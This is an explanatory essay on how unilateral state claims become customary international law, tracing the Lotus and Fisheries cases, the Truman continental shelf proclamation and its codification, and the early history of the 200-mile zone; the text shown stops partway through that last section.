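# How unilateral national claims to govern emerging technologies can become accepted international law

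## How one state's claim can come to bind others

International law has no legislature, so states make most of its rules by treaty, which binds only the states that join, or through custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states generally do and accept as law. Sometimes a state takes a shorter route and makes a unilateral claim. It announces that it may control a resource or activity that no state controlled before, although other states have not recognised its authority to do so. New technologies have often prompted such claims by putting something valuable within reach for the first time, as offshore drilling, long-range fishing fleets and satellites did.

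National claims to the seabed next to the coast (the continental shelf) and to a 200-mile zone of sea became law for all states. In 1976 a group of equatorial states claimed the stretch of satellite orbit above them, but other states rejected the claim. Governments are now arguing over mining on the deep seabed and the Moon, and some have begun to assert powers over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The law on whether such claims succeed is older than most of these technologies, and courts developed much of it in disputes about ships and fishing.

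### Four kinds of claim

National claims differ in how much they demand of other states. The most demanding are claims to exclusive rights over a resource. When the United States declared in 1945 that it controlled the minerals of its continental shelf, every other state had to either stay out or contest the claim. A state that claims only to regulate an activity leaves the place open to others but subjects everyone there to its rules, as Canada did in 1970 when it set pollution standards for all ships in Arctic waters, including foreign ones.

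A state can license its own nationals to do something, such as mine the deep seabed, in a place beyond national jurisdiction, meaning a place that belongs to no state. Foreign companies can ignore the licence, but it is worth little to an investor unless other states respect what the licensee takes, and some states deny that anyone may take it without common agreement. A state can also regulate what people do in another country because the consequences reach its own territory or market.

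These kinds of claim overlap. A government that licenses one company to use a patch of seabed, and expects everyone else to keep off it, has gone some way towards claiming the patch. Still, it helps to ask how much a claimant demands of outsiders, because the more it demands, the more it needs them to accept the claim.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers separate prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules for conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to make people obey them. The classic case arose on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine for manslaughter. France protested,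 and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The Permanent Court gave judgment in 1927.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it needed no permission as long as it broke no rule. The judges split evenly, and Turkey won on the President's casting vote. The majority held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. But they also held that, within its own territory, a state is largely free to apply its laws and its courts to events abroad unless a specific rule prohibits it. The majority found no rule that barred Turkey from prosecuting Demons. The effects of the offence had occurred on a Turkish ship, which they treated like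 Turkish territory, and they knew of no government that had protested criminal laws of this type.

Loder, one of the dissenting judges, rejected so wide a freedom. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, he started from the premise that because states are independent of one another, no state's criminal law can bind anyone outside its territory. He regarded this as a matter of logic and saw no need to prove it as a custom. The prevailing view among scholars today is also closer to France's position than the judgment was. Under that view, a state that regulates conduct abroad should be able to name a recognised basis for doing so, such as the offender's nationality or effects on its own territory. States reversed the result for collisions by treaty in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which allows only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state to prosecute.

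The limit on enforcement has lasted better. A state can make rules for people overseas, but its police cannot go there to enforce them, so it has to wait until the person, ship or money comes within its reach. Turkey could try Demons because the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople.

*Lotus* therefore supports the argument that a government may regulate or license without asking other governments first, but it does not oblige them to respect the result. They have to accept the claim before it binds them, and where there is no treaty, that acceptance has to come through custom.

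### What makes a custom

*Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) is the standard modern account of how to identify custom. The International Law Commission, the UN General Assembly's body for developing and codifying international law, wrote it as guidance for courts and governments. It concludes that a rule of custom exists where there is a general practice that states accept as law. Each of these two elements must be proved separately. A practice may be only a habit, as when states roll out red carpets for visiting presidents without believing that the law requires it. Nor does a shared legal conviction create a rule of custom if states don't act on it.

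State practice includes words as well as physical acts, so statutes, court rulings, diplomatic notes and formal protests all count. Secret conduct cannot contribute until other states learn of it. The conduct of companies, such as drilling firms or satellite operators, counts only to the extent that states endorse it or react to it. Practice must also be widespread, representative and consistent, although the Commission did not require unanimity or perfect compliance.

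The second element, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, is the belief that a practice is legally required or permitted, and not merely convenient. The Commission looks for this belief both among the states that follow the practice and among those in a position to react to it. With a unilateral claim, other states' reactions usually matter most, because the claimant's view of its own rights is already clear.

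A state's silence about another state's practice can count as acceptance, which is called acquiescence. The United Nations commentary sets two conditions for this. First, the circumstances must have called for a response, usually because the practice harmed the silent state's interests or rights. Second, the state must have been in a position to respond, which means that it knew of the practice, or must have known because of the publicity, and had enough time and ability to act. A government that heard of a claim only last month has therefore not accepted it by staying silent, and in most cases neither has one whose interests the claim does not affect.

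A state that protests but fails to stop a rule from forming may still qualify for a narrow exception, as a persistent objector. If it objected while the rule was still forming, the rule does not bind it for as long as it maintains the objection. The Commission requires the state to object clearly, to make its objection known to other states, and to repeat it whenever silence would suggest that it had given up. Words are enough, and the state does not have to back them with force. A state that drops its objection cannot resume it later. The Commission's example is the group of states that held out for a territorial sea of three, four or six miles while a twelve-mile limit was gaining support.

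If enough states object, there is no general practice, and so no rule from which an objector would need an exemption. A claimant facing protest therefore needs to know how many states object and which ones.

### Norway's baselines

The Anglo-Norwegian *Fisheries* case of 1951 illustrates most of these ideas. A coastal state measures its territorial sea outwards from a baseline, which is normally the low-water mark on the shore. This is awkward in northern Norway, where fjords cut far inland, one of them for 75 nautical miles, and much of the coast lies behind the *skjærgaard*, a fringe of about 120,000 islands, rocks and reefs by Norway's count. Norway joined the outermost points with straight lines and measured its four-mile territorial sea from there, which pushed the limit farther out to sea and enclosed rich fishing grounds.

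British fishermen had stayed out of Norway's coastal waters for 300 years after complaints from the King of Norway, according to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 18 December 1951* (1951), a short summary of the case. They returned in 1906 in trawlers with powerful new gear, which started the dispute. Norway set the limits of its fishing zone by decree in 1935, and Britain took Norway to court after it arrested many British trawlers in 1948 and 1949.

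Britain accepted Norway's four-mile limit but challenged the straight baselines from which Norway measured it. It argued, among other things, that a baseline could be no longer than ten miles unless Norway had a historic title to the waters behind it. The International Court of Justice (1951) replied that some states used a ten-mile limit for bays and others did not, so no general rule existed. In any event, the court added, the limit could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. In the French text of the judgment, which is authoritative, the court described the limit as *inopposable* to Norway. A rule or claim is opposable to a state if it has legal effect against that state, whatever its effect on others.

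The International Court of Justice then considered whether Norway could enforce its own system against Britain. Norway had applied the system consistently since 1869, when it drew a line 26 miles long, and no foreign government had objected to its decrees of 1869 and 1889. Britain first formally protested in July 1933, more than sixty years later, and said it had not known of the system. The Court did not accept this explanation, because Britain was a maritime power on the North Sea with a large interest in the fisheries. France had asked Norway to explain the 1869 decree at once, and Britain had later tried to bring Norway into a fisheries convention. Norway's refusal to join had raised the question of how it drew its lines. The Court therefore held that Norway could enforce its system against Britain. The judges approved Norway's method by ten votes to two and the lines themselves by eight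 to four.

The judges reasoned that only the coastal state can draw its baselines, but that "the validity of the delimitation with regard to other States depends upon international law". They therefore checked whether Norway's lines followed the general direction of the coast and whether the enclosed waters were closely tied to the land. They also gave some weight to the local population's long dependence on fishing, and found that Norway's lines met the legal requirements.

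This limits how far the case supports unilateral claims. Norway could rely on both its geography and decades of toleration by other states, so the Court did not have to decide whether toleration alone would have made lines valid that general law forbade. Norway's counsel argued that it was applying the general law to an unusual coast, not asking for an exception. Judge Hackworth voted with the majority for a different reason, because he thought Norway had proved a historic title to the waters.

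### How quickly custom can form

Norway could point to more than half a century without objections from other states, but states that claim something because of a new technology seldom have that long. The leading authority on how quickly custom can form is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule for dividing the shelf between neighbours had become customary law and so bound West Germany, which was not a party to the treaty. The Court disagreed, but in paragraphs 72 to 74 it explained what would have persuaded it.

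The rule must first be of a kind that could serve as a general rule of law. It can become binding within a short period, but state practice during that period must have been "both extensive and virtually uniform", must include that of the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and must show a general recognition that a legal rule is involved. In effect, the Court allowed widespread and consistent practice to make up for a lack of time. The Commission followed the Court in the United Nations commentary and required no particular duration.

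The 1969 test concerned a rule that began in a treaty, and many unilateral claims are eventually written into treaties. The Commission describes three ways a treaty rule can match custom. The treaty may write down an existing custom, settle one that was still emerging, or start a new practice that later becomes custom. The evidence is harder to interpret in the third case, because parties that follow the treaty among themselves may simply be keeping their promises. The Commission therefore gives particular weight to how parties treat states outside the treaty and how those states behave.

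### The first claimant's problem

Custom poses an old puzzle because it requires states to act in the belief that the law already allows what they are doing. A state that claims something new cannot correctly believe this. If the old rule forbade the act, the first claimant broke the law, and it is hard to see how a breach can help create a right.

The answer that Anthony D'Amato, an American international lawyer, gave in *The Concept of Custom in International Law* (1971) was to ask whether someone had openly stated the legal rule that the act was supposed to illustrate, instead of looking for a belief, which is difficult to find in a state. On this view, the first state to depart from the old rule still breaches it. But once the new rule is on record, other states know what accepting it would commit them to, and each one that follows the example weakens the old rule and strengthens the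 new one. The difficulty is that nothing marks when a run of breaches becomes a rule.

In a 1965 article on the UN General Assembly's early resolutions on outer space, Bin Cheng, a specialist in air and space law, argued that *opinio juris*, the shared conviction of states that a rule is law, is enough to create custom. On this view, practice is only evidence of that conviction, so a rule can form without decades of conduct if states clearly share it. Cheng called the result "instant" customary law. The idea suited space law because two states had launched nearly everything and the others had little practice of their own.

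The Commission rejected this idea. It wrote in the United Nations commentary that some time must pass for a general practice to emerge, and that a resolution cannot create custom by itself, though it may be evidence of what states think the law is. It added that states and courts have not accepted theories that remove one of custom's two elements. This seems to rule out Cheng's proposal and also D'Amato's, at least as a full replacement for *opinio juris*.

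The puzzle causes less trouble in practice than in theory, because the Commission also looks for acceptance among the states that react. Whether those states accept the claim matters much more than whether the first claimant was sincere. How the claimant defends itself also matters, because the International Court has held, in a passage the Commission quotes, that a state that breaks a rule but pleads an exception contained in that rule confirms the rule. A government that wants to change the law therefore has to say that it is claiming a new right, and accept the protests that follow.

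### Whose practice counts most

The 1969 test gives a special place to "specially affected" states. The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni criticizes this doctrine as one of several tools, along with the persistent objector rule, that let powerful states shape custom. Although the practice of all states matters in theory, the states of the Global North can declare themselves specially affected by almost anything and discount the practice of the others.

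*Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) describes how the United States complained that a study of the customary law of war by the International Committee of the Red Cross gave states with little history of armed conflict the same weight as states with much more experience. Commenting on the International Law Commission's work, the United States also argued that only the practice of states that participate in an activity should determine custom. For a new technology, this could leave a handful of governments to determine custom, because very few can participate at the start.

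Sulaiman replies that the doctrine does not have to work this way. The judges introduced it themselves in 1969, without a proposal from Germany or its opponents, and were thinking of the coastal states that a rule on dividing the shelf would affect. Which states are specially affected depends on the rule in question. In a later fisheries case, one judge singled out Iceland, which was not a great power, because its economy relied almost entirely on fishing. The Red Cross study likewise counted states that receive humanitarian aid among those specially affected by the rules on aid. China told the Commission that size and strength should not matter. The African Union used the doctrine on behalf of former colonies in the proceedings over the Chagos Archipelago, and Pakistan invoked it for vulnerable states in the recent climate proceedings.

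The Commission agrees, and wrote that the term does not refer to the relative power of states. The critics of the "most powerful states" reading therefore have the stronger argument about what the doctrine means. But Sulaiman concedes that the effort has not yet led to definite outcomes, and the International Court did not refer to the 1969 passage at all in its climate opinion. States with ships, rigs and rockets also produce practice earlier and in greater quantity than states without them. The others have to rely largely on protest, and their objections count only if they voice them.

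### A looser standard in 2023?

These requirements are demanding on paper, but whether the International Court always applies them is open to doubt. The main recent example is its 2023 judgment in *Nicaragua v. Colombia*. Nicaragua claimed a continental shelf that extended more than 200 nautical miles from its own coast and into the area within 200 miles of Colombia's. The Court held that customary law does not permit this. As evidence, it cited states' submissions to the UN commission on the outer limits of the shelf, in which the great majority had not claimed areas so close to another state. It took this restraint to indicate *opinio juris*, even though other considerations might partly explain it.

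Four judges dissented, and Kong and Chen (2025), in *A critical Analysis of the ICJ's Identification of Customary International Law*, object that the Court did not apply the two-element approach at all. They argue that the practice was not widespread, representative or consistent enough, and that the Court inferred the legal conviction from conduct that states may have had other reasons for. They conclude that the Court in effect rewrote part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

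The point about motives seems right. The UN commission's procedures restrict what it will do with disputed areas, so a government may leave such an area out simply to keep the rest of its submission moving. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what the government thinks the law is. But the judgment gives claimants little encouragement, because the rule that the Court found on this thin evidence limited a state's claim. It is much less certain that the judges would be as easily satisfied by evidence for a rule that enlarged one state's rights at the expense of others.

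## The continental shelf, 1945 to 1969, and its later extension

The continental shelf is the clearest example of a unilateral claim that eventually expanded every coastal state's rights. The shelf is the gently sloping seabed next to a landmass, and it usually ends at a depth of less than 200 metres, where the seabed drops more steeply. In 1945 no general rule gave a coastal state the right to the oil and minerals under the shelf beyond its territorial sea. By 1969 the International Court of Justice regarded this right as so well established that a state did not have to claim it.

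### Seabed law before 1945

The US territorial sea was three miles wide. Just Security's *Crisis as Catalyst*, an essay on the history of seabed minerals, describes the deposits farther out as *res nullius*, property that belongs to nobody until somebody takes it. In theory, any company with the equipment could have drilled there, but it would have had no legal way to stop a rival from drilling next to it. Oil companies asked the US government for secure rights in the Gulf of Mexico, and it declined. Since no one had yet used the rule to stake a claim, there was little to lose if it changed.

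Britain and Venezuela had already divided seabed by treaty in the Gulf of Paria, a shallow, almost enclosed sea between Venezuela and Trinidad, then a British colony. On 26 February 1942 the two governments drew a line through the gulf's submarine areas, and each promised to make no claim on the other's side. Britain annexed its part by an order of 6 August 1942, and Trinidad issued rules for submarine oil mining in May 1945. The American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) listed all three documents among official texts on the shelf. But the treaty bound only its two parties, and neither argued that coastal states in general own the seabed off their shores.

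Henry Jones, a legal historian at Durham University, traces the idea much further back in *The Invention of the Continental Shelf* (2026), to an arbitration in the 1850s between the British Crown and the Duchy of Cornwall, the estate of the heir to the throne, over tin mines that ran out under the sea. He followed the precedents cited by the first international lawyers to write about the shelf, and concludes that the dispute produced the legal arguments that the later doctrine needed. The American papers offer some support for this, because the White House pointed in 1945 to ore mines that ran under the sea from England and Chile. But the Cornish dispute was between two British owners, and a miner who tunnels out from the shore has no foreign competitors. The case may therefore explain where the concepts came from, but not why foreign governments accepted them.

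### What Truman claimed

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman issued Proclamation 2667, which declared that the United States regarded the natural resources of the seabed and subsoil of its continental shelf as "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control" (Truman, 1945). The White House put the shelf's area at 750,000 square miles. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, was delighted and, according to Black (2018) in *Continental Shelf Expansion*, compared the acquisition to the Louisiana Purchase from France in 1803.

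Truman gave four reasons why the coastal state should control these resources. Nobody could extract or conserve them without cooperation and protection from the shore. The shelf could be seen as an extension of the land and thus "naturally appurtenant to it". Undersea deposits were often part of a pool that lay within the state's territory. The state also had to watch what others did close to its shores to protect itself.

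Every coastal state could repeat Truman's reasons word for word, because none was peculiar to the United States. He did not say that Americans had discovered the oil, occupied the seabed, or had the best drilling equipment. Any state that used his argument would find it awkward to deny the American claim.

Truman's claim also required little of other countries. He claimed the shelf's resources, not the shelf itself, and stated that the waters above remained high seas, open to free navigation. Where the shelf reached another country, the two states were to settle the boundary "in accordance with equitable principles". At the time, American wells off California still stood within the three-mile limit, so no foreign company had to give up a working well farther out. The main omission was an outer limit. According to the accompanying press release, the shelf generally meant seabed under no more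 than 100 fathoms (600 feet) of water, but the proclamation set no depth.

### Whom Washington consulted

The claim was unilateral, but it did not surprise the governments most likely to object. Ickes had suggested it to President Roosevelt in June 1943. *Resources of the Continental Shelf and Coastal Fisheries* (Ickes, 1945), a memorandum he signed with the acting Secretary of State, listed Canada, Newfoundland, Mexico, the Soviet Union, Britain and Cuba as governments whose agreement was desirable. Roosevelt approved the plan on 31 March 1945, and Truman confirmed it after Roosevelt's death.

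Eugene Dooman, a State Department official, held many of the talks. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Dooman, 1945) records that he gave the Canadian embassy the text on 26 April and said it would be "most gratifying" if Canada went along. Mexican diplomats received the text the next day, with an invitation to adopt a similar policy. On 12 May, Dooman told a Soviet diplomat that making the same claim would be in the Soviet Union's interest and that he hoped Moscow would act at the same time as Washington. When the diplomat asked whether the United States planned to propose a treaty, Dooman said it did not, at least to begin with.

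These governments probably could not have changed much. Dooman told the Soviet embassy that the timing would depend on their comments, but by July he was telling the British that it was too late for amendments. Ickes (1945) had complained to the Secretary of State on 28 June that the time for "obstruction" was over. So the talks were closer to advance notice than to negotiation. But notice has legal value, because a government that receives it cannot later plead ignorance, as Britain tried to do against Norway. The Americans also offered each government the same right that they were about to claim.

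### The fisheries proclamation

On the same day, Truman (1945) issued a second proclamation, *Proclamation 2668*, which announced that the United States regarded it as proper to set up fish conservation zones in parts of the high seas next to its coasts. The United States would regulate alone where only Americans had fished on a substantial scale, and by agreement with other governments where their nationals had legitimately fished alongside Americans. Other states could set up similar zones, provided they recognised existing American fishing interests there.

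Fisheries already had users, and Britain objected to the policy before the text was public. In early July it asked Washington to confine the policy to North American waters and to drop the exclusive control over grounds that only Americans had developed. A British diplomat told Dooman that an "ultra-nationalistic" European country might use the American principle to claim fisheries on the high seas. Dooman (1945) refused to revise the text or give up control of the Alaska salmon fishery, though he offered to clarify in a press release where the policy applied. Officials later named Japanese fishing off Alaska as one of the reasons for the policy, according to the Timaru Herald's *U.S. Oil Rights* (1945), a news report from that week.

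The same British diplomat had brought no comment on the shelf. When Dooman asked about it, the diplomat guessed that his government had very little interest in it. Britain had a fishing fleet to protect, and it had already annexed a piece of seabed itself.

The United States issued both proclamations on the same day, when it was the most powerful state in the world, and both cited new technology and a need for conservation. Only the shelf claim succeeded immediately, and the United States never set up a zone under the fisheries proclamation. Neither technology nor power can explain this difference. The better explanation is that the fisheries claim threatened a resource that other states were already using.

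### How other states reacted

Mexico issued a declaration on its own shelf and fisheries in October 1945, a month after Truman's proclamations. The United States called it "gratifying" that Mexico had taken similar action, in a reply published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Argentina followed in October 1946, but it claimed sovereignty over both the shelf and the sea above it. Chile and Peru went further in 1947 with claims that reached 200 miles from the coast. In July 1948 the United States protested to all three governments, saying they had departed from the principles of the U.S. proclamations.

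Britain extended the boundaries of Jamaica and the Bahamas to include their continental shelves in 1948. Saudi Arabia claimed the seabed off its coast in May 1949, and in June the British-protected rulers of the Persian Gulf, including those of Bahrain, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Kuwait, issued their own proclamations. Cosford's *The Continental Shelf 1910-1945* counts some twenty-four nations that followed the American example.

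Most protests were against claims that went beyond Truman's. Apart from the American notes of 1948, the main dispute was over pearl shell. Australia proclaimed rights over its shelf in 1953 and applied them to the oyster beds off its northern coast, where Japanese divers had worked for decades. Japan denied that the doctrine was established law or that it covered shellfish. The two governments agreed to take the question to the International Court but never did.

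No major power opposed the basic claim to minerals. Just Security attributes this to the old rule having no beneficiaries to defend it and to the distractions of the post-war years. Some of the silence still fits the conditions for acquiescence well. Britain had known of the policy since May 1945 and could have replied, as its objections on fishing show. It then went beyond silence by making its own shelf claims for its colonies. Japan and Germany were under occupation in 1945, so their failure to protest then is little evidence of acquiescence.

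### Was it law by 1951?

Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who later became a judge of the International Court, thought that the law had already changed. He wrote in 1950 that a major change had seldom happened peacefully so fast and "amidst more general acquiescence and approval" (quoted in Baumert 2018, *The Outer Limits of the Continental Shelf Under Customary International Law*).

The following year an arbitrator, the British judge Lord Asquith, disagreed. The ruler of Abu Dhabi had granted an oil concession to Petroleum Development (Trucial Coast) Ltd in 1939, and after his shelf proclamation of 1949 he granted the offshore area to an American firm, Superior Oil. Petroleum Development argued that it already held those rights. Asquith ruled that its concession included the seabed of the territorial sea but not the shelf beyond. He reasoned that nobody had heard of the doctrine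 in 1939, so the parties could not have meant the contract to cover the shelf. He added that even in 1951 the doctrine was not yet an established rule, because it had too many "ragged ends and unfilled blanks".

Asquith did not need this last point, since the meaning of a contract from 1939 could not depend on the law of 1951. A private arbitration over a concession also carries less weight than a judgment between states. But his objection was reasonable, because governments disagreed about whether they were claiming minerals, the whole seabed or the sea as well, and about how far out their claims went. Lauterpacht was also right to be impressed by how few states had denied that the coastal state had some right, but Asquith was asking what that right was.

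Scharf (2013), in *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf*, calls the episode a "Grotian moment", after the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, meaning a period of fundamental change in which custom forms unusually fast. He argues that post-war economic needs and new technology together made this possible. He also says Lauterpacht called the result virtually "instant custom", though lawyers usually credit that phrase to Bin Cheng. The label fits the speed with which governments copied the claim, but it fits the content of the rule less well, since this was not written down until 1958 and was still incomplete then. Scharf's two causes were also present for fisheries, where no comparable rule followed for decades.

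### The 1958 Convention

The International Law Commission set out to fill the gaps Asquith had identified. Its first draft, in 1951, gave the coastal state "control and jurisdiction" over the shelf for exploring it and exploiting its resources. In commentary reprinted by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1952), the Commission limited the shelf to the seabed and subsoil, excluding the waters above. It noted that some states had claimed up to 200 miles, but that the sea at that distance was generally too deep for anyone to exploit the subsoil. It wanted to deal with fishing separately. The Commission was therefore codifying Truman's claim without the Latin American additions.

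The Commission had more trouble with the outer limit. The 1951 draft extended the shelf as far as the depth of water allowed exploitation. In 1953 the Commission switched to a fixed depth of 200 metres, which was easier to apply but would go out of date as drilling improved. In 1956 it combined the two tests. States adopted the result in Geneva on 29 April 1958 as the Convention on the Continental Shelf, which took effect in 1964.

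Article 1 of the convention defined the shelf as the seabed and subsoil "adjacent to the coast" but outside the territorial sea, to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper wherever the depth of the water "admits of the exploitation" of the resources. Article 2 gave the coastal state sovereign rights, which were exclusive but fell short of full sovereignty because they covered only exploring the shelf and exploiting its natural resources. Those resources included shellfish and other species that live on or in the seabed. Japan, which lost the argument over including these species, did not join the convention. Article 3 left the water above the shelf as high seas.

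Under Article 2, no one else may explore or exploit the shelf without the coastal state's express consent, even if that state does nothing with it. The state's rights do not depend on occupation or proclamation, so a poor country with no drilling rigs received the same legal protection as the United States. This gave many governments a reason to support the rule long before they could exploit their own shelves. It also removed the risk of a race in which the first company to arrive would own the field.

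By contrast, the exploitability test in Article 1, read literally, let a coastal state's rights expand as its engineering improved, until in theory coastal states would have divided the entire ocean floor. Baumert points out that the drafters did not intend this, and the word "adjacent" was some obstacle to it. But industry soon read the text broadly. In January 1968 the Interior Department asked its oil advisers to help it settle a position on deep-sea petroleum, which led to the National Petroleum Council's *Petroleum Resources Under the Ocean Floor* (1968). The Council and other industry and legal groups told Congress that national jurisdiction already covered the whole continental margin, the submerged part of the continent. The margin includes the shelf, the steeper slope beyond it and part of the rise, the apron of sediment at the bottom of the slope.

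In May 1970, President Nixon proposed a treaty in which all states would give up national claims beyond a depth of 200 metres. Serious proposals within the US government thus ranged from a limit of 200 metres to one of several thousand.

### What the Court decided in 1969

Denmark, the Netherlands and West Germany accepted that each had a shelf under the North Sea, but disagreed about the boundaries between their shelves. Article 6 of the 1958 Convention provided that, without an agreement or special circumstances, neighbours should use the equidistance line, on which every point is equally far from both coasts. Because Germany's coast curves inwards between its two neighbours, equidistance lines would have met in front of it and left Germany with a small wedge of seabed close to shore. Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, so its neighbours had to rely on customary law.

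The International Court of Justice rejected their argument by eleven votes to six. It distinguished equidistance from the basic right in Articles 1 to 3, which it described as reflecting or crystallizing "received or at least emergent rules of customary international law". One reason was that the convention allowed a state to join but exclude Article 6 by making a reservation, while it allowed no reservations to the first three articles. If governments may opt out of a rule when they sign, they probably do not regard it as already binding on everyone.

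The drafting history also suggested that equidistance was not already custom. The International Law Commission had taken it from a committee of experts and proposed it with hesitation, partly as an experiment. Later practice had not turned it into custom either. Denmark and the Netherlands could cite about fifteen equidistant boundaries, but more than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they may only have been applying the treaty. The judges saw no evidence that the other states drew equidistant lines because they felt obliged to.

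The Court had far less to examine on the basic right, because none of the three governments disputed it. It called Truman's proclamation the starting point of the law and said that its main doctrine, that the coastal state has an "original, natural, and exclusive" right to the shelf, had come to prevail over all others. The judges turned Truman's second reason, that the shelf is an extension of the land, into a legal principle they called natural prolongation. They also took from the proclamation the method of drawing boundaries, which was agreement in accordance with equitable principles.

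The judgment did not settle when the right had become law. Its phrase "received or at least emergent" leaves open the possibility that the rule was still forming when the diplomats met in Geneva. One can say only that an arbitrator could deny the rule in 1951 and that no party before the Court wanted to in 1969.

### The outer limit and Article 76

The Court did not need to decide where the shelf ended towards the open ocean. In December 1969, ten months after the judgment, the UN General Assembly declared that customary law on the limit was "inconclusive". States with broad continental margins took advantage of the uncertainty. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea in 1974, Canada spoke for nine of them, including India, Mexico and Norway. It argued that these states had long ago established rights to the edge of the margin through legislation and drilling permits, and that it would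 be unfair to ignore those rights. Chile added that exploitability was part of customary law. Australia had combined the exploitability test with the Court's concept of natural prolongation and found that both led to the edge of the margin.

Other states had reason to resist, because every mile of shelf reduced the seabed that belonged to no one. The bargain is in Articles 76 and 82 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Every coastal state has a shelf of at least 200 nautical miles, whatever the shape of the seabed. Where the continental margin continues farther, the state can draw the shelf's outer edge up to 60 miles beyond the foot of the continental slope, or as far out as the sediment's thickness is at least one per cent of the distance back to the foot. In most cases the edge must also be either within 350 miles of the coast or no more than 100 miles beyond the point where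 the water is 2,500 metres deep.

In return, a state that extracts minerals beyond 200 miles must pay the convention's parties one per cent of the value of production in the sixth year, rising to seven per cent from the twelfth. It must also send its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a body of scientists that makes recommendations. Limits that a state sets on the basis of those recommendations are final and binding. Just Security puts the coastal states' total at about 160 million square kilometres, nearly half of the ocean floor beyond the territorial sea.

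### The American limits of 2023

The United States never joined the 1982 convention, but on 19 December 2023 the State Department published coordinates for the outer edge of the US continental shelf beyond 200 miles. The areas lie in seven regions and total about a million square kilometres (380,000 square miles), according to Baumert (2024), in *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles*. They include large areas in the Arctic, the Bering Sea and the Atlantic. Baumert is a State Department lawyer who wrote in a personal capacity, and his two articles contain the most detailed defence of the American position.

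A state outside the convention can defend an extended shelf claim by arguing that the formula in Article 76 is now customary law, which non-parties may use. Baumert collected laws from states that had not joined the convention or that acted before it took effect. India and Pakistan defined their shelves by the outer edge of the continental margin in 1976, and Venezuela and Syria, which have never joined, did the same in the early 2000s. These laws are useful evidence of custom because the states were not simply carrying out treaty duties. In 2012 the International Court of Justice accepted that the general definition in the first paragraph of Article 76 is custom, but it declined to decide whether the paragraphs containing the detailed formula are too. Baumert argues that the first paragraph makes sense only together with the formula, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea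 had also read them together that year.

He adds that Washington has held this view since 1987 and that no other state had objected. The lack of objections is weaker evidence than it seems, because the view first appeared in an internal memorandum and foreign governments had no American coordinates to object to until 2023. In March 2024 Russia announced that it did not recognise the new limits and accused the United States of applying the convention selectively.

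Tommy Koh of Singapore, who presided over the conference, said at its close in 1982 that Article 76 contained new law, which states with broad margins had obtained in return for sharing revenue. In his opinion, a state outside the convention could not invoke it. Just Security similarly complains that the United States treats the permissive parts of the convention as customary law and the restrictive parts as binding only on its members. Baumert regards the duties to submit data to the commission and to make payments as binding only under the treaty. He notes that there is hardly any state practice on payments and that both duties depend on institutions the convention created.

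Baumert's argument is stronger on method, because custom forms rule by rule and a bargain in a treaty does not by itself bind outsiders. But it lets the United States have the larger shelf without making the payments that persuaded other states to accept it. Some American critics of the convention see this as an advantage. Groves (2024), in *The U.S. Should Issue an Extended Continental Shelf Proclamation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, opposes joining the convention partly because of the payments, and urges the president to proclaim the new limits as Truman did.

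The comparison with Truman is less favourable than it appears. Any coastal state could claim the right he claimed in 1945 on the same terms, but only states whose continental margins extend beyond 200 miles can claim rights there. Such claims also reduce the area of seabed that the parties to the 1982 convention have agreed to hold in common, which gives those parties a reason to object that few governments had in 1945.

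## The 200-mile zone, 1947 to 1985

In 1947 Chile and Peru went further than Truman and claimed the sea as well as the seabed, out to 200 miles. Neither was a naval power, and both were asking fishing nations to give up a freedom those nations already used. The great maritime powers resisted such claims for almost three decades. By 1985 the International Court of Justice regarded a 200-mile zone as customary law, although the zone gave coastal states fewer rights than Chile and Peru had claimed.

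### Fishing rights before 1947

Traditionally, a coastal state controlled fishing only in its territorial sea, which the main maritime powers limited to three miles. The United States, Britain and Canada championed this limit for decades, according to *Modern Ocean Law* (2004), an article on relations among the three countries.

The United States had itself tried to get around the limit. After buying Alaska from Russia in 1867, it banned the killing of fur seals in the Bering Sea, and from 1886 it seized British vessels that hunted them more than three miles from shore. *Origins and Evolution of the Exclusive Economic Zone* recounts the arbitration that followed, in which the United States argued that it owned the seals that frequented its islands and was protecting them as a trustee for all nations. In 1893 the arbitrators ruled that it had no right of property or protection in seals outside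 its territorial sea. But they agreed that the seals needed protection, and drew up hunting rules for both countries.

Governments met at The Hague in 1930 to agree on the width of the territorial sea, but failed. The three-mile rule therefore rested on the practice of states that benefited from it. Countries whose fleets could fish far from home benefited most from open seas.

### The Santiago Declaration

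Truman's doctrine offered little to countries on the west coast of South America, where the seabed drops steeply close to shore. Chile responded with its own claim on 23 June 1947, and Peru followed within weeks. Both governments claimed the seabed at any depth and as much of the sea as they needed to protect its resources, according to World Fishing's *The 200-mile limit's origins*. They also set up protection zones for whaling and deep-sea fishing out to 200 miles from the coast.

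The figure of 200 miles seems to have been partly an accident. World Fishing traces it to a map in a magazine article about the Panama Declaration of 1939, in which the American republics asked the countries at war to keep the fighting away from their shores. *La Declaración de Santiago de 1952 sobre Zona Marítima* (Vargas Carreño, 1973) notes that Costa Rica also claimed 200 miles in 1948, as did El Salvador in 1950.

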